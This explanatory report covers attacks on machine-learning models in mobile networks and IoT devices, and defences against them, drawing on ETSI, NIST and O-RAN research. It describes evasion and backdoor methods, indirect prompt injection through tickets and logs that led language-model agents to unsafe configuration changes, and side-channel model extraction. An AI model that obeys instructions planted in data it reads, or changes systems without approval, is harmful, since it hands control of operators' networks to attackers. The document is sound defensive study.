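# Securing machine-learning models in IoT and telecom systems, and the role of ETSI's Securing AI group

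## Where do machine-learning models run in IoT and telecom systems?

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers that a training program fitted to data. Mobile operators use such models to spot faults, predict congestion and move phones between cells. Companies that run Internet of Things (IoT) systems, in which sensors and machines report over a network, use them to interpret images and readings. Securing a model means stopping attackers from fooling it, corrupting it, copying it or extracting its training data. The Securing AI group at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) works only on this problem. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, and oneM2M, the partnership that specifies a common service platform for IoT devices, address it within their own systems.

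### An IoT system

A warehouse might have cameras at its loading doors, each with an image sensor, a small processor and a radio. The cameras connect to a gateway, a box on the site that gathers traffic from dozens of devices and forwards it over a mobile or fixed line to a service platform. The platform registers the devices, stores their readings and controls who may read them. Applications use the platform's data, for example to show dispatchers which doors are free.

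Models can run at each of these points. The camera may hold a classifier, a model that sorts each image into a category such as "lorry", "person" or "empty". Sending only the label saves bandwidth, but nobody downstream can check a wrong label against the image. The gateway may hold an intrusion detector that has learned each device's normal traffic and raises an alarm when, for example, a thermostat starts contacting unfamiliar addresses. The platform is well suited to preparing data and keeping models for many devices at once. ETSI's *AI enablement to oneM2M* (2023), a oneM2M study that ETSI published under its own number, includes use cases for detecting patterns in video streams, calibrating sensors, creating datasets and managing models. The dispatchers' application may forecast the afternoon's queue.

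### A 5G network

A 5G network also has four parts that matter here. The phone connects by radio to a base station, and the base stations together form the radio network. The radio network connects to the core, a set of programs that check subscriptions, track where phones are and connect them to the internet. A management system configures and monitors all this equipment. The control plane carries signalling, such as the messages that move a call to another cell, while the user plane carries the user's data.

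In the core network, models run mainly in the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) says the NWDAF collects events from the management system and from the core functions that handle movement, data sessions, policy and subscriber records. It can contain a part that trains models, a part that derives analytics, or both. Among other tasks, it flags phones that someone may have hijacked or misused. The signs include switching repeatedly between neighbouring cells, appearing in an unexpected place, or producing traffic that looks like part of a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood one target.

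The NWDAF passes such results on, for example to Management Data Analytics, the management system's analysis capability. Management Data Analytics combines them with alarms, performance measurements and configuration data, and its output can include a predicted failure, a probable cause and a recommended action.

In the radio network, 3GPP has specified three uses for models: saving energy, balancing load between cells and improving handovers (when a phone moves from one cell to the next). A base station or a management node can train the model on phones' locations, predicted paths and past movements. In O-RAN, an open design for radio networks, models can also run on the RAN Intelligent Controller, where operators install applications called xApps, often from other companies. An xApp might use a model to predict which cell is about to fill up and shift phones away from it in under a second.

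Phones can also run models, which they receive from the core or an outside application server. Language models are beginning to appear in the management system. ETSI considers older kinds of model sufficient for much of the work, including the first detection of errors, but sees a role for generative AI after detection. For example, once a detector has found a new threat, a language model could write and deploy the firewall rules against it. ETSI also expects language models to sort trouble tickets and write the configuration files that describe new equipment.

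### The life of one model

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) divides a model's life cycle into nine stages: data acquisition, data curation, design, build, training, testing, deployment, results and updates. A handover model that runs on phones is a good example because almost every stage involves a different party.

**Data collection.** Phones report signal strength and location, and base stations add records of past handovers. The operator controls the functions that gather these reports but not the phones themselves, so a phone's owner or malware on it can send false reports. The operator's engineers or a contractor then clean the data, put the numbers on a common scale and choose which quantities the model will use. They can damage the data deliberately or through carelessness, and ETSI treats both as threats to the data's integrity.

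During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters until its error on the collected examples is small. The operator or a vendor may run the training, on its own machines or a cloud company's. Anyone who supplied data, a software library or a ready-made starting model has a chance to interfere. ETSI's problem statement ranks training as the most critical stage, since it sets the system's baseline behaviour, and finds no security problems peculiar to machine learning in the design and build stages. That second finding looks too generous, because *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes backdoors that an attacker hides in the structure of a model. This is a risk when the developer hands training to an outside company.

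During evaluation, engineers test the model on data kept out of training. Because telecom systems count as critical infrastructure, ETSI suggests that new models may need a separate test bed. Engineers can evaluate a model entirely there if it stays fixed after training, but a model that keeps learning in service also needs continuous evaluation in the live network. Whoever picks the test data controls the evaluation, and can miss a hidden behaviour that only one rare input triggers if the data lacks that input.

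**Distribution.** ETSI describes three routes to the phone.

- In the control plane, the operator's signalling security encrypts the model and guards it against tampering and replay. A large model could, however, crowd out the signalling for which the control plane exists.
- The user plane has room for large files, and an outside company can encrypt the model from end to end. The operator then cannot inspect or control what arrives, though its customers will blame it when handovers fail.
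- A hybrid route sets up the keys through the control plane, under an arrangement that the home operator, the serving operator and the model's owner share, and sends the file through the user plane.

The sender controls this stage. An intruder on the sender's servers could replace the model before encryption, which would then protect the wrong model in transit.

During inference, the model uses the phone's measurements to choose a cell. The operator may have written the software, but the phone's owner holds the hardware and can study the model or feed it false measurements. An outsider with a transmitter can also alter the radio signals that the phone measures. A trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor, gives better protection, but ETSI warns that it may be slower than an ordinary processor or graphics chip.

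To update a model, the operator or vendor sends new parameters, often after training on fresh data. Collecting that data gives an attacker who missed the first round another chance to tamper with it. ETSI also warns that an update can activate a backdoor planted during the original training.

**Disposal.** The last of ETSI's nine stages covers updates, but old models remain on second-hand phones, in backups and on gateways left in cabinets. The operator can delete its own copies, but deleting the others depends on whoever owns the device. An attacker can still use an old copy if the new model is similar, because inputs that fool one model often fool another built for the same task. Vassilev and colleagues call this transferability.

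### The main classes of attack

An attacker can break into the server that runs a model, as with any software. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity and classify the attacks that exploit how models learn from data. The table lists the main classes. Its load-balancing and trouble-ticket examples are based on ETSI's telecom report.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
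|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that the deployed model gives a wrong output | Stickers on a road sign make a camera's classifier misread it |
| Poisoning | Changes training data or model updates so that the model learns something wrong | False sensor readings teach a fault detector that a real fault is normal |
| Backdoor | Uses poisoning to plant a hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | A load-balancing model works well until a certain traffic pattern appears, then overloads one cell |
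| Privacy attack | Uses a model to learn about its training data | Queries to a model show whether one subscriber's records were in the training set |
| Model extraction | Copies a model's parameters, structure or behaviour without permission | A rival queries a vendor's online model and trains a copy on the answers |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a dataset, library or model before the victim obtains it | A gateway maker builds on a free model that contains a backdoor |
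| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text that a language model will read | A customer hides a command in a trouble ticket that a language model sorts |

The classes of attack overlap, and NIST and ETSI divide them differently. NIST's taxonomy treats backdoors as a kind of poisoning and model extraction as a kind of privacy attack. ETSI's problem statement puts backdoors in a separate class because the attacker has to act twice, once during training and again to supply the trigger. The term "model poisoning" is more confusing. In ETSI's problem statement, it means replacing the whole deployed model with another. In NIST's taxonomy, it means any attack that works through control of the model's parameters, most often in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates that each computed on its own data. Readers who want to apply a defence from one document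 to the other should check which kind of model poisoning it addresses.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text. In direct injection, the attacker is the user typing to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker puts text where the model will later fetch it, such as a web page or a log file. The indirect form matters more for a network operator because equipment logs can record text that outsiders chose.

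NIST's taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong outputs, or obtaining private information. For generative AI it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. ETSI's telecom report takes its attack classes and goals from NIST but has "abuse violation" where NIST's 2025 edition has misuse. For readers who cite NIST's attack codes, NIST has flagged an error on one page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues, for correction in a later revision.

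Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack, which ETSI calls "full knowledge", assumes the attacker knows everything about the model. A black-box attack, or "zero knowledge" in ETSI's terms, assumes little more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Keeping a model's details secret offers only limited protection, because recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries.

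ETSI says many attacks on machine-learning models have stayed academic because attackers had no motive or reward, but it sees practical attacks increasing. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, yet they list real cases, including a campaign of millions of emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In a study they cite of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. Real attackers seem to use the simplest method that works, so the sophistication of published attacks is a poor guide to the risk.

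### What sets connected systems apart

Models in IoT and telecom systems face some risks beyond those of a model on a company's own server. The largest is that their inputs come from strangers' devices. A bank's model mostly uses the bank's own records, while the NWDAF depends on events caused by millions of phones that the operator doesn't own. Retraining increases the risk. Detectors that protect industrial control systems, for instance, often retrain on data from the running plant because sensor signals drift as equipment ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

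Attacks on network models take more work than the image literature suggests. An attacker can change any pixel of an image slightly, but network traffic has to obey its protocols or it will not arrive. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods carried over directly from continuous data, such as images, produced examples that could not exist in such constrained settings. However, researchers have built attack methods that respect the constraints.

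Much of the hardware is also within anyone's reach. An attacker can work undisturbed on the model in a camera on a pole or a gateway in an unlocked cabinet. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that a chip emits while it computes, without breaking into its software. Limiting the number of queries is a common defence against model extraction online, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has physical access to the chip.

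IoT devices have limited computing power and stay in service for a long time. A battery-powered sensor has little capacity for a defence that runs the model many times on each input. It is also a good target for what NIST's taxonomy calls an energy-latency attack, in which the attacker chooses inputs that make the model compute longer and use more power. Long service is a problem because attackers may learn to defeat a defence after it is installed. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. One team they cite circumvented 13 published defences against evasion. If researchers break a defence built into an electricity meter, and the maker cannot update the meter, it may keep running with the broken defence for a decade.

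Model outputs can also trigger actions without human review. A person who reads a doubtful answer from a chatbot can reject it. But in the self-healing network that ETSI describes, one system identifies a fault, a language model writes the configuration and code changes to repair it, and an orchestration system may apply them automatically. An attacker who can fake a convincing fault can therefore cause a change to the live network. Operators still have good reason to want this automation, because it lets them repair faults faster than any human team could.

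### What a standards body publishes

A standards body brings together manufacturers, operators, public authorities and researchers to agree on common texts, so that products from different makers work together or meet the same requirements. It starts or changes a document by adopting a work item, a formal decision that sets the scope and schedule. In ETSI's documents, normative text states what a product or organisation has to do to conform, and informative text explains or advises. A Technical Report (TR) is a study and sets no requirements. A Technical Specification (TS) sets requirements that ETSI's members have agreed among themselves. A European Standard (EN) also sets requirements, and it carries more weight because national standards organisations vote to approve it. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" to mark a requirement. The telecom report, a TR, omits "shall" from its list of defined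 verbs and states that normative references do not apply to it, so an operator can neither conform to it nor violate it. NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary guidance. Even a TS or an EN binds a company only when the company adopts it or when a contract or law calls for it.

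## How can a model in a mobile network be attacked?

ETSI's telecom report describes the jobs that operators give to models and how an attacker could interfere with each one. It contains no measurements from a mobile network. Since 2023, research teams have provided measurements by attacking models on small test networks and in emulators. They have also tested some of the defences that ETSI recommends.

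### The threats ETSI describes

The table condenses the analysis for eight uses.

| Use of the model | What the attacker changes | What the network then does wrong | Mitigation ETSI names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Live measurements, log lines or training data | Treats an attack as normal and passes the error on to other systems | None specific to this use |
| Root-cause analysis | Training data, by tampering or by planting a backdoor | Repairs the wrong thing, or occupies staff while a second attack runs | Training on adversarial samples |
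| Predictive maintenance | Hardware readings or training data | Flags healthy parts, or misses a part that is about to fail | Robust training, ensembling |
| Self-healing | Training data of the language model that plans repairs | Applies a repair that leaves a weakness open, or runs vulnerable code | Sandboxing, detection of malicious prompts |
| Mobility optimisation | Performance measurements over time | Hands phones over to worse cells | Robust training, ensembling |
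| Load balancing | Training data, with a trigger for later use | Overloads the cells that the attacker chose | Robust training, ensembling |
| Network design | Design data or training data; the attacker may also capture prompts | Wastes resources, deploys weak code or leaks its plans | Sanitising prompts, against leaks only |
| Trouble tickets | The text of a ticket | Reveals private data or gives a customer a false answer | Sanitising prompts, retrieval-augmented generation |

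Ensembling means running several models and combining their answers, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once. A sandbox is a closed environment where generated code can run without touching the live network. Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents to answer from, such as the operator's help pages.

ETSI also looks at two commercial uses. Small, smooth changes to the input of a model that predicts customer losses can make it underestimate those losses, which costs the operator revenue. A system that protects service agreements runs diagnosis, planning and repair in sequence, so it has the weaknesses of all three.

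ETSI lists more attacks for anomaly detection than for any other use, but it offers no specific mitigation, only a general remark that operators should strictly monitor AI agents. It credits one of the attacks, a poisoning experiment, to Nguyen and colleagues, but omits the study from its reference list. The researchers labelled chosen patterns of malicious activity as harmless in the training data. The resulting detectors consistently missed those patterns but otherwise worked well.

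The advice against poisoning is weak too. For root-cause analysis, ETSI describes an attacker who corrupts the training data. ETSI then recommends training with adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to mislead the model. This prepares the model for altered inputs in service but does not remove false examples already in the data. The load-balancing advice has the same flaw because it refers back to robust training and ensembling, and three models trained on the same poisoned records may well agree on the wrong answer.

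### How an attacker finds the right change

Suppose a detector reads three features of a device's traffic, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Feature *a* is the rate of new connections, *b* is the number of destinations and *c* is the irregularity of the timing. The detector computes the score 0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* and raises an alarm when it is above 0.70.

A hijacked device with the features (0.9, 0.8, 0.6) scores 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81, and the alarm goes off. If the attacker lowers each feature by 0.12, to (0.78, 0.68, 0.48), the score drops to 0.69 and the alarm doesn't go off, although the device is still attacking at nearly the same pace.

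The weights show the attacker where effort pays. Lowering *a* alone by 0.22 would be enough, while *c* alone would have to fall by 0.55. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, but anyone who knows its parameters can compute something that does the same job. This is the gradient, which gives, for every input value, how fast the model's error changes when that value changes. The simplest attack that uses it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

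x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, L the model's error and ∇L the gradient of that error with respect to the input. The attacker picks ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any one value. Because only the sign of the gradient is used, every value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the error. In the example, all three features move down, and because the weights add up to 1, the score falls by exactly ε.

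The gradient of a neural network differs from point to point, so a single large step can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every value within ε of the original. Both methods tend to be more effective on large inputs, because the effects of thousands of small changes add up. A detector with three features may need a change of 0.12 in each, while an image of 128 by 128 pixels gives the attacker 16,384 values to change.

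In a network, however, the attacker can rarely set the features directly, because the network computes them from the traffic the attacker sends. The attack itself also depends on some features. If the hijacked device has to keep *a* at 0.9 to flood its target, *b* and *c* must each fall by 0.22. Other features depend on one another. A cleaner radio signal normally brings fewer transmission errors, for example, so an arbitrary combination of values would look odd. Traffic also has to obey its protocols, so *SAGE-5GC* (2026), a set of guidelines for testing anomaly detectors in the 5G core, considers attackers who manipulate features subtly and stay within the protocol rules.

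These limits mostly disappear for an attacker who can write to the database where the finished features are stored.

### Malicious apps on the radio controller

O-RAN has such a database. Its near-real-time controller runs control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the applications on it, called xApps, read and write radio measurements through an interface called the Shared Data Layer. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) considers that an attack through a malicious xApp requires fewer resources than jamming or enrolling a fake base station. It also cites a finding by the O-RAN Alliance's security group that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation.

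In three linked experiments, a malicious xApp runs alongside a legitimate one that checks the signal from phones for jamming. If the legitimate xApp detects jamming, the base station responds, for example by packing data less densely into the signal so that more of it gets through. The malicious xApp alters the stored signal measurements before the legitimate one reads them.

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the first of these in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*. They assumed a white-box attacker, with full knowledge of the model. The xApp ran on a controller in the laboratory, but MATLAB simulated the 5G network around it. On 2,400 simulated test signals the classifier was 99.9% accurate. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero with ε at only 0.04, whereas FGSM at high strength reduced it only to the level of guessing among the three classes. The classifier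 often wrongly reported a kind of interference for which the base station changes its modulation, so the base station made that change when it should not have and lost far more bits.

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, moved the experiment to real radio. Their testbed had a base station, a phone and a jammer, all built from software-defined radios, and the attacker again knew the model completely. They attacked one version of the xApp that took spectrograms (pictures of signal strength across time and frequency) as input, and another that took four key performance measurements: signal quality, bit rate, error rate and modulation scheme. With ε at 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the performance measurements.

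In the network test, the phone sent data for 180 seconds and the jammer came on halfway through. Under attack, the xApp missed the jamming, throughput dropped and the error rate rose. FGSM did slightly more damage than the five-step PGD attack, although PGD is stronger in theory. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the control loop's timing, because PGD took longer to alter the newest entry in the database.

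*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model. The malicious xApp can read only the stored inputs and the legitimate xApp's outputs. It trains a copy of the model on those pairs, computes a perturbation that fools the copy, and relies on the same perturbation to fool the original too. The best copy matched the original's output on 99.6% of inputs.

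Computing each FGSM perturbation took too long for a loop that closes within a second. It took 4 seconds with that copy and 1.4 seconds with a lighter one, so 87.5% and 64.5% of the spectrograms, respectively, would have gone through unaltered. Gajjar and colleagues solved this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance that misleads the model when added to almost any input. They built it from 350 observed predictions.

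The universal pattern has to be much stronger than an attack tailored to each input. With the best copy, the xApp's accuracy was still 98.8% at ε = 0.1 and 89.2% at 0.2, and it fell to 37.3% at 0.5. Chiejina and colleagues had reduced accuracy to zero at 0.1. Gajjar and colleagues call their attack comparable to the white-box one, which seems generous given these figures. Even so, in the over-the-air test their pattern made the xApp miss the jammer and reduced throughput more consistently than the slower, tailored attack did.

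Their other target was an rApp, an application on O-RAN's slower controller, where decisions take from a second to hours. This rApp saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. Its model was trained on 40 days of load data from a real city network and attacked in a commercial emulator. At ε = 0.5, the attacker's pattern caused a wrong decision in 90% of attempts and the specific wrong decision the attacker wanted in 69%. At ε = 0.05, the figures were 7.5% and 1.2%. In the emulated network, the attacker switched off two of six capacity cells at peak time. All the users of those two cells moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, which could not carry the extra load, and throughput dropped sharply.

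### False reports, forecasts and poisoned training

An attacker can mislead a model in the network's controller by altering the data sent to it, without breaking into the controller. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes such an attack by an untrustworthy cell within the network, which can happen when several companies supply or run the equipment. A traffic-steering xApp, an application on the controller, predicts the quality that phones would get in each cell and moves them to the better one. The rogue cell trains its own model to imitate the xApp's and uses the imitation to find small changes to its performance reports that raise its predicted quality. It then sends the altered reports through the normal channel, and the controller stores them as legitimate data. As a result, the xApp moves more phones to the cell than its real quality justifies.

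Evasion also works this way against forecasting models in general. The attacker tries to push the predicted number up or down, rather than move an input across a classifier's decision boundary. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) studies this type of model with data from 5G networks. The effect of a wrong forecast depends on how it is used. An error of a few per cent in predicted load may change nothing, or it may be enough to make a power-saving application switch off a cell.

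The core network has similar loops. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025) connected an implementation of the NWDAF to open-source 5G cores and extended the session management function, which sets up users' data connections, to respond automatically to the NWDAF's results. The loop was built for security and worked, but an attacker who misleads the analytics can also use it to influence how the core treats a connection, without breaking into either function. This risk is inferred from the design, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the attacks on xApps, which have been measured.

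Attackers can also use radio signals. Gajjar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which specially shaped waveforms made wireless classifiers err, although the attacker had no access to the system. They also describe a jammer that exploited a model's output without having to fool the model. It subscribed to a controller's analytics as an authorised customer and used them to time its interference. It did about as much harm as a jammer that transmits constantly but used far less energy.

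Poisoning can last longer than the other attacks because the fault stays in the model. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) notes that altered samples can easily slip into a training set because O-RAN processes so much data. Operators may also buy an xApp policy containing a backdoor that their tests miss. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a market in ready-made policies is growing because training a good one by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) costs more than many operators can sustain. Poisoning through federated learning raises separate problems that belong in the discussion of IoT devices.

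### Prompt injection in network operations

Tickets, alarms, logs and chat messages can carry indirect prompt injections to a language model that helps run a network. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives examples from cloud logs. Whoever sends a request chooses its parameters and user-agent string, and a good log records both word for word.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) measured how often such text leads to a dangerous action. In each of its 130 scenarios, a model receives a task from an operator together with a document such as a ticket or log extract, then picks one of six tools. Some tools are harmless, such as those for fetching logs or opening a ticket, but one reveals the network's internal layout and another changes its configuration.

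In 80 scenarios the document contains an attack. Half of these attacks are blunt, such as an order to ignore policy, and half are plausible, such as a false claim that a manager has approved the change. Another 40 scenarios involve routine work, and the last 10 involve a legitimate, approved configuration change. Shayoni and colleagues ran all the scenarios on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker could write the documents but could not change the operator's approval records.

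| Protection | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 72.7% | 100% |
| Instructions repeated after the document | 21.7% | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Markers around untrusted text | 18.3% | 77.5% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model, without the document | 10.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
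| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |

Without protection, the plausible attacks succeeded in 97.5% of cases and the blunt ones in 67.5%. With markers around the text, 28.3% still succeeded. These rates are averages, and the results differed widely between models. With markers, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 48.75%. An operator who tests a safety prompt on one model and later switches to another would therefore have to test it again.

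The check in the last line of the table is ordinary software that compares the model's proposed change with the operator's approval system. It lets the change through only if the tool, the device and the exact configuration match an approved request within its maintenance window. No text in a ticket can satisfy the check, so the zero follows from the design as long as the approval records are sound. The experiment showed that the check did not get in the way, since all 30 test runs with approved changes went through. However, somebody has to approve each change beforehand, and the self-healing networks that ETSI describes are attractive partly because they could do without that step.

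The tools in this benchmark were mock-ups, each test ended after one action, and the models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026. But attacks have also worked on larger models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Pasquini and colleagues planted instructions in system telemetry, the measurements and logs that IT-operations agents read. They subverted agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 90% of attempts on average, and their text evaded three prompt-injection detectors.

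A filter that uses the structure of the telemetry may work better than one that looks for suspicious wording. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, apparently the same one, in which agents compromised their own server clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attack without harming normal performance. This makes sense for logs, where a field for a program's name would rarely need to contain a paragraph of advice. It would help less with trouble tickets, which are meant to contain free text.

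For tickets, ETSI relies on sanitising prompts and retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval from the operator's own help pages makes invented answers less likely. But ETSI also suggests that a language model could summarise solved tickets as recommended procedures and feed the solutions back into the model. An instruction hidden in one ticket could then end up in the recommended procedures, unless a person reviews the summary before it is added.

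### How well the defences hold

Chiejina and colleagues and Gajjar and colleagues tested the same two defences on similar xApps and came to opposite rankings.

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with correct labels, to the training data. Defensive distillation trains one model to give softer probabilities, such as 80% and 20% instead of 99% and 1%, and then trains a second model of the same size on those probabilities. The aim is to make the output change more gradually with the input, so that an attacker learns less from the gradient.

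| | Chiejina and colleagues | Gajjar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Complete | Inputs and answers only |
| Altered inputs used in adversarial training | One strength, ε = 0.02 | Seven strengths, from 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Distillation | Accuracy back to 96% and 98.3% | Attack needed an average change 0.05 larger |
| Adversarial training | Little help for spectrograms, some for performance measurements | Attack needed an average change 0.16 larger |

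Part of the difference comes from how each team trained its model. Chiejina and colleagues trained theirs on only very weak attacks and then tested it against attacks up to five times as strong, so adversarial training was unlikely to work. Gajjar and colleagues believe that their attacker got around distillation by copying the defended model's behaviour, because the copy has usable gradients regardless of how distillation changed the original's. If they are right, distillation mainly stops attackers who need the original's gradients, and its near-perfect recovery in the earlier study is weak evidence that it would stop attackers who adapt. Chiejina and colleagues also tried only two attack methods and left stronger optimisation attacks for later work.

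Adversarial training held up better but still failed once the average change reached about 0.35, even though the defenders had the considerable advantage of generating their training examples with the same kind of copy that the attacker used. A real operator would have to guess what kind of copy an attacker had. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026), a survey, warns that models can overfit to the adversarial examples they have seen and become less robust to new attacks, and that the extra computation may be too much for equipment in the radio network. In Gajjar and colleagues' experiment, the training set grew from 1,500 examples to 12,000. The finished model runs no slower, so the extra computation is needed only during training, but it is repeated at every retraining.

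Checks on the input could complement this. If adversarial training forces the attacker to make large changes, a program could detect them by comparing new measurements with recent ones. Chiejina and colleagues note that a person could already see the difference in their altered spectrograms at ε = 0.03, but no person watches a loop that runs several times a second. Gajjar and colleagues propose automatic anomaly detection on the shared database but have not tested it. If the detector is also a learned model, an attacker can try to evade it too. A fixed rule, such as requiring signal quality and error rate to be consistent, gives the attacker less to exploit.

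Isolating xApps addresses the cause of the problem, because the malicious xApp in all three interference experiments needed write access to data that another xApp reads. Gajjar and colleagues acknowledge that O-RAN already requires authentication and role-based access, but they argue that operators can grant a role too many rights, that a signed application can still contain dormant malicious code, and that most controllers do not monitor applications after installation. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) likewise warns that a malicious xApp can do more damage where permission boundaries and isolation are weak. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which maps the experimental work, lists two proposals for tighter control. One issues access tokens to xApps, and the other traces their activity and decides on access as they run.

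Limiting applications to read-only access to each other's data seems to offer the most protection for the effort among these measures. It needs no retraining, and the operator doesn't have to guess the attacker's method. It would not stop a rogue cell, which sends false reports through the proper channel, or an xApp whose legitimate job is to process measurements for other applications. An operator still needs input checks and a more robust model to defend against those.

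### From the testbed to a live network

The experiments leave little doubt that ordinary attack methods work on this class of model within the time limits of a radio controller. The damage to an operator is harder to estimate. Chiejina and colleagues used one base station, one phone, a simplified interface between controller and base station, and a jammer deliberately made powerful so that a missed detection would cause harm. A live network has many cells, and other mechanisms may compensate when one application makes a mistake. Gajjar and colleagues add that frequent model updates and fast loops can make an attack on an xApp short-lived, so the attacker has to sustain it with precise timing. The slower rApps give an attacker more time to prepare, and one wrong decision by an rApp can affect many cells for longer.

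The white-box assumption overstates the ability of most attackers, though perhaps not of an insider or a supplier. The attacks that use malicious xApps also assume that the xApps have write access, which depends on how each network is configured. Defenders' results call for caution too, because *SAGE-5GC* finds that researchers have evaluated most machine-learning detectors for 5G under conditions that real deployments can hardly meet. The accuracy of 98% or more that the models had before these attacks may therefore hold only in the laboratory.

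None of this work, including ETSI's, documents an attack on a model in a live operator's network. Gajjar and colleagues list real telecom breaches, including the leak of 26.96 million user records at SK Telecom, the theft of information about nearly 18,000 organisations from NTT Com, and a misconfiguration at Virgin Media O2 that exposed the locations of devices. All three came from failures of ordinary security, and none involved fooling or corrupting a model. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that operators are safe, because a cell overloaded by an attack on a model looks much like one that is simply busy, and an operator who doesn't log the model's inputs can't tell the two apart afterwards.

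## How can a model on or across IoT devices be attacked?

The malicious xApps in the O-RAN experiments had to run on an operator's controller. IoT devices are easier to get access to, because anyone can buy the same camera or smart plug, open it and study the model inside. Attackers can also infect thousands of such devices over the internet and use them to attack models elsewhere, such as the intrusion detector on a gateway or a model that many homes train together.

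### Copying the model from a device

The easiest way to copy a model is to read its file. Many apps and devices store the model alongside their other software, so anyone who downloads the app or reads the memory chip obtains every parameter. The attacker can then sell the model or use its gradients to prepare a white-box evasion attack offline.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from the Chinese and US markets. Of the apps that ran models on the phone, 41% left them unprotected. Encryption often helped little, because the researchers could recover encrypted models with what they called unsophisticated analysis. An app has to decrypt a model before running it, so the key or the decrypted copy is on the phone at some point. The survey is six years old and covers only phones, so its 41% figure is a poor guide to how many cameras or meters have unprotected models today.

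If a chip's maker has locked its memory against direct reading, an attacker has to use side channels, which are physical traces of the computation such as power consumption, timing and electromagnetic emission. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used side channels to reconstruct small neural networks on two common microcontrollers, the 8-bit ATmega328P and the 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3.

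The attack works because the chip's emission grows with the number of ones in the binary form of the number it is moving. Suppose the model multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 3, 5 and 6. If the weight is 5, the products are 15, 25 and 30, whose binary forms contain 4, 3 and 4 ones. If the weight is 3, the products are 9, 15 and 18, with 2, 4 and 2 ones. A signal that dips at the second input therefore fits a weight of 5 and rules out 3.

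Real signals are noisy, so Batina and colleagues took 1,000 measurements and chose the candidate weight whose predictions correlated best with the measurements. They recovered weights to within about 0.01. An attacker can tolerate that error because a network with slightly wrong weights gives nearly the same answers, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless.

Timing revealed the activation functions, which turn each neuron's weighted sum into its output. On the 8-bit chip, the simplest one, ReLU, took about 6 microseconds, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Tanh and sigmoid take similar times on average, but their timing varies with the input in different ways. The neurons appear in the recording as repeated patterns that a person can count. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can use its outputs as known inputs for attacking the next, so the work grows only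 in proportion to the size of the network.

These networks were tiny (one had three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons), and the researchers opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal. They reported that attacking the 32-bit Cortex-M3 took twice as many measurements, and they showed one weight recovered from it. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists the study's 2019 version as unsuccessful at extracting parameters from a 32-bit chip, so the evidence for complete recovery is firm only for the older 8-bit chip.

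The equipment for an attack can be cheap. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used a $3 sensor on the power cable of a graphics processor to identify the structure of the networks running on it.

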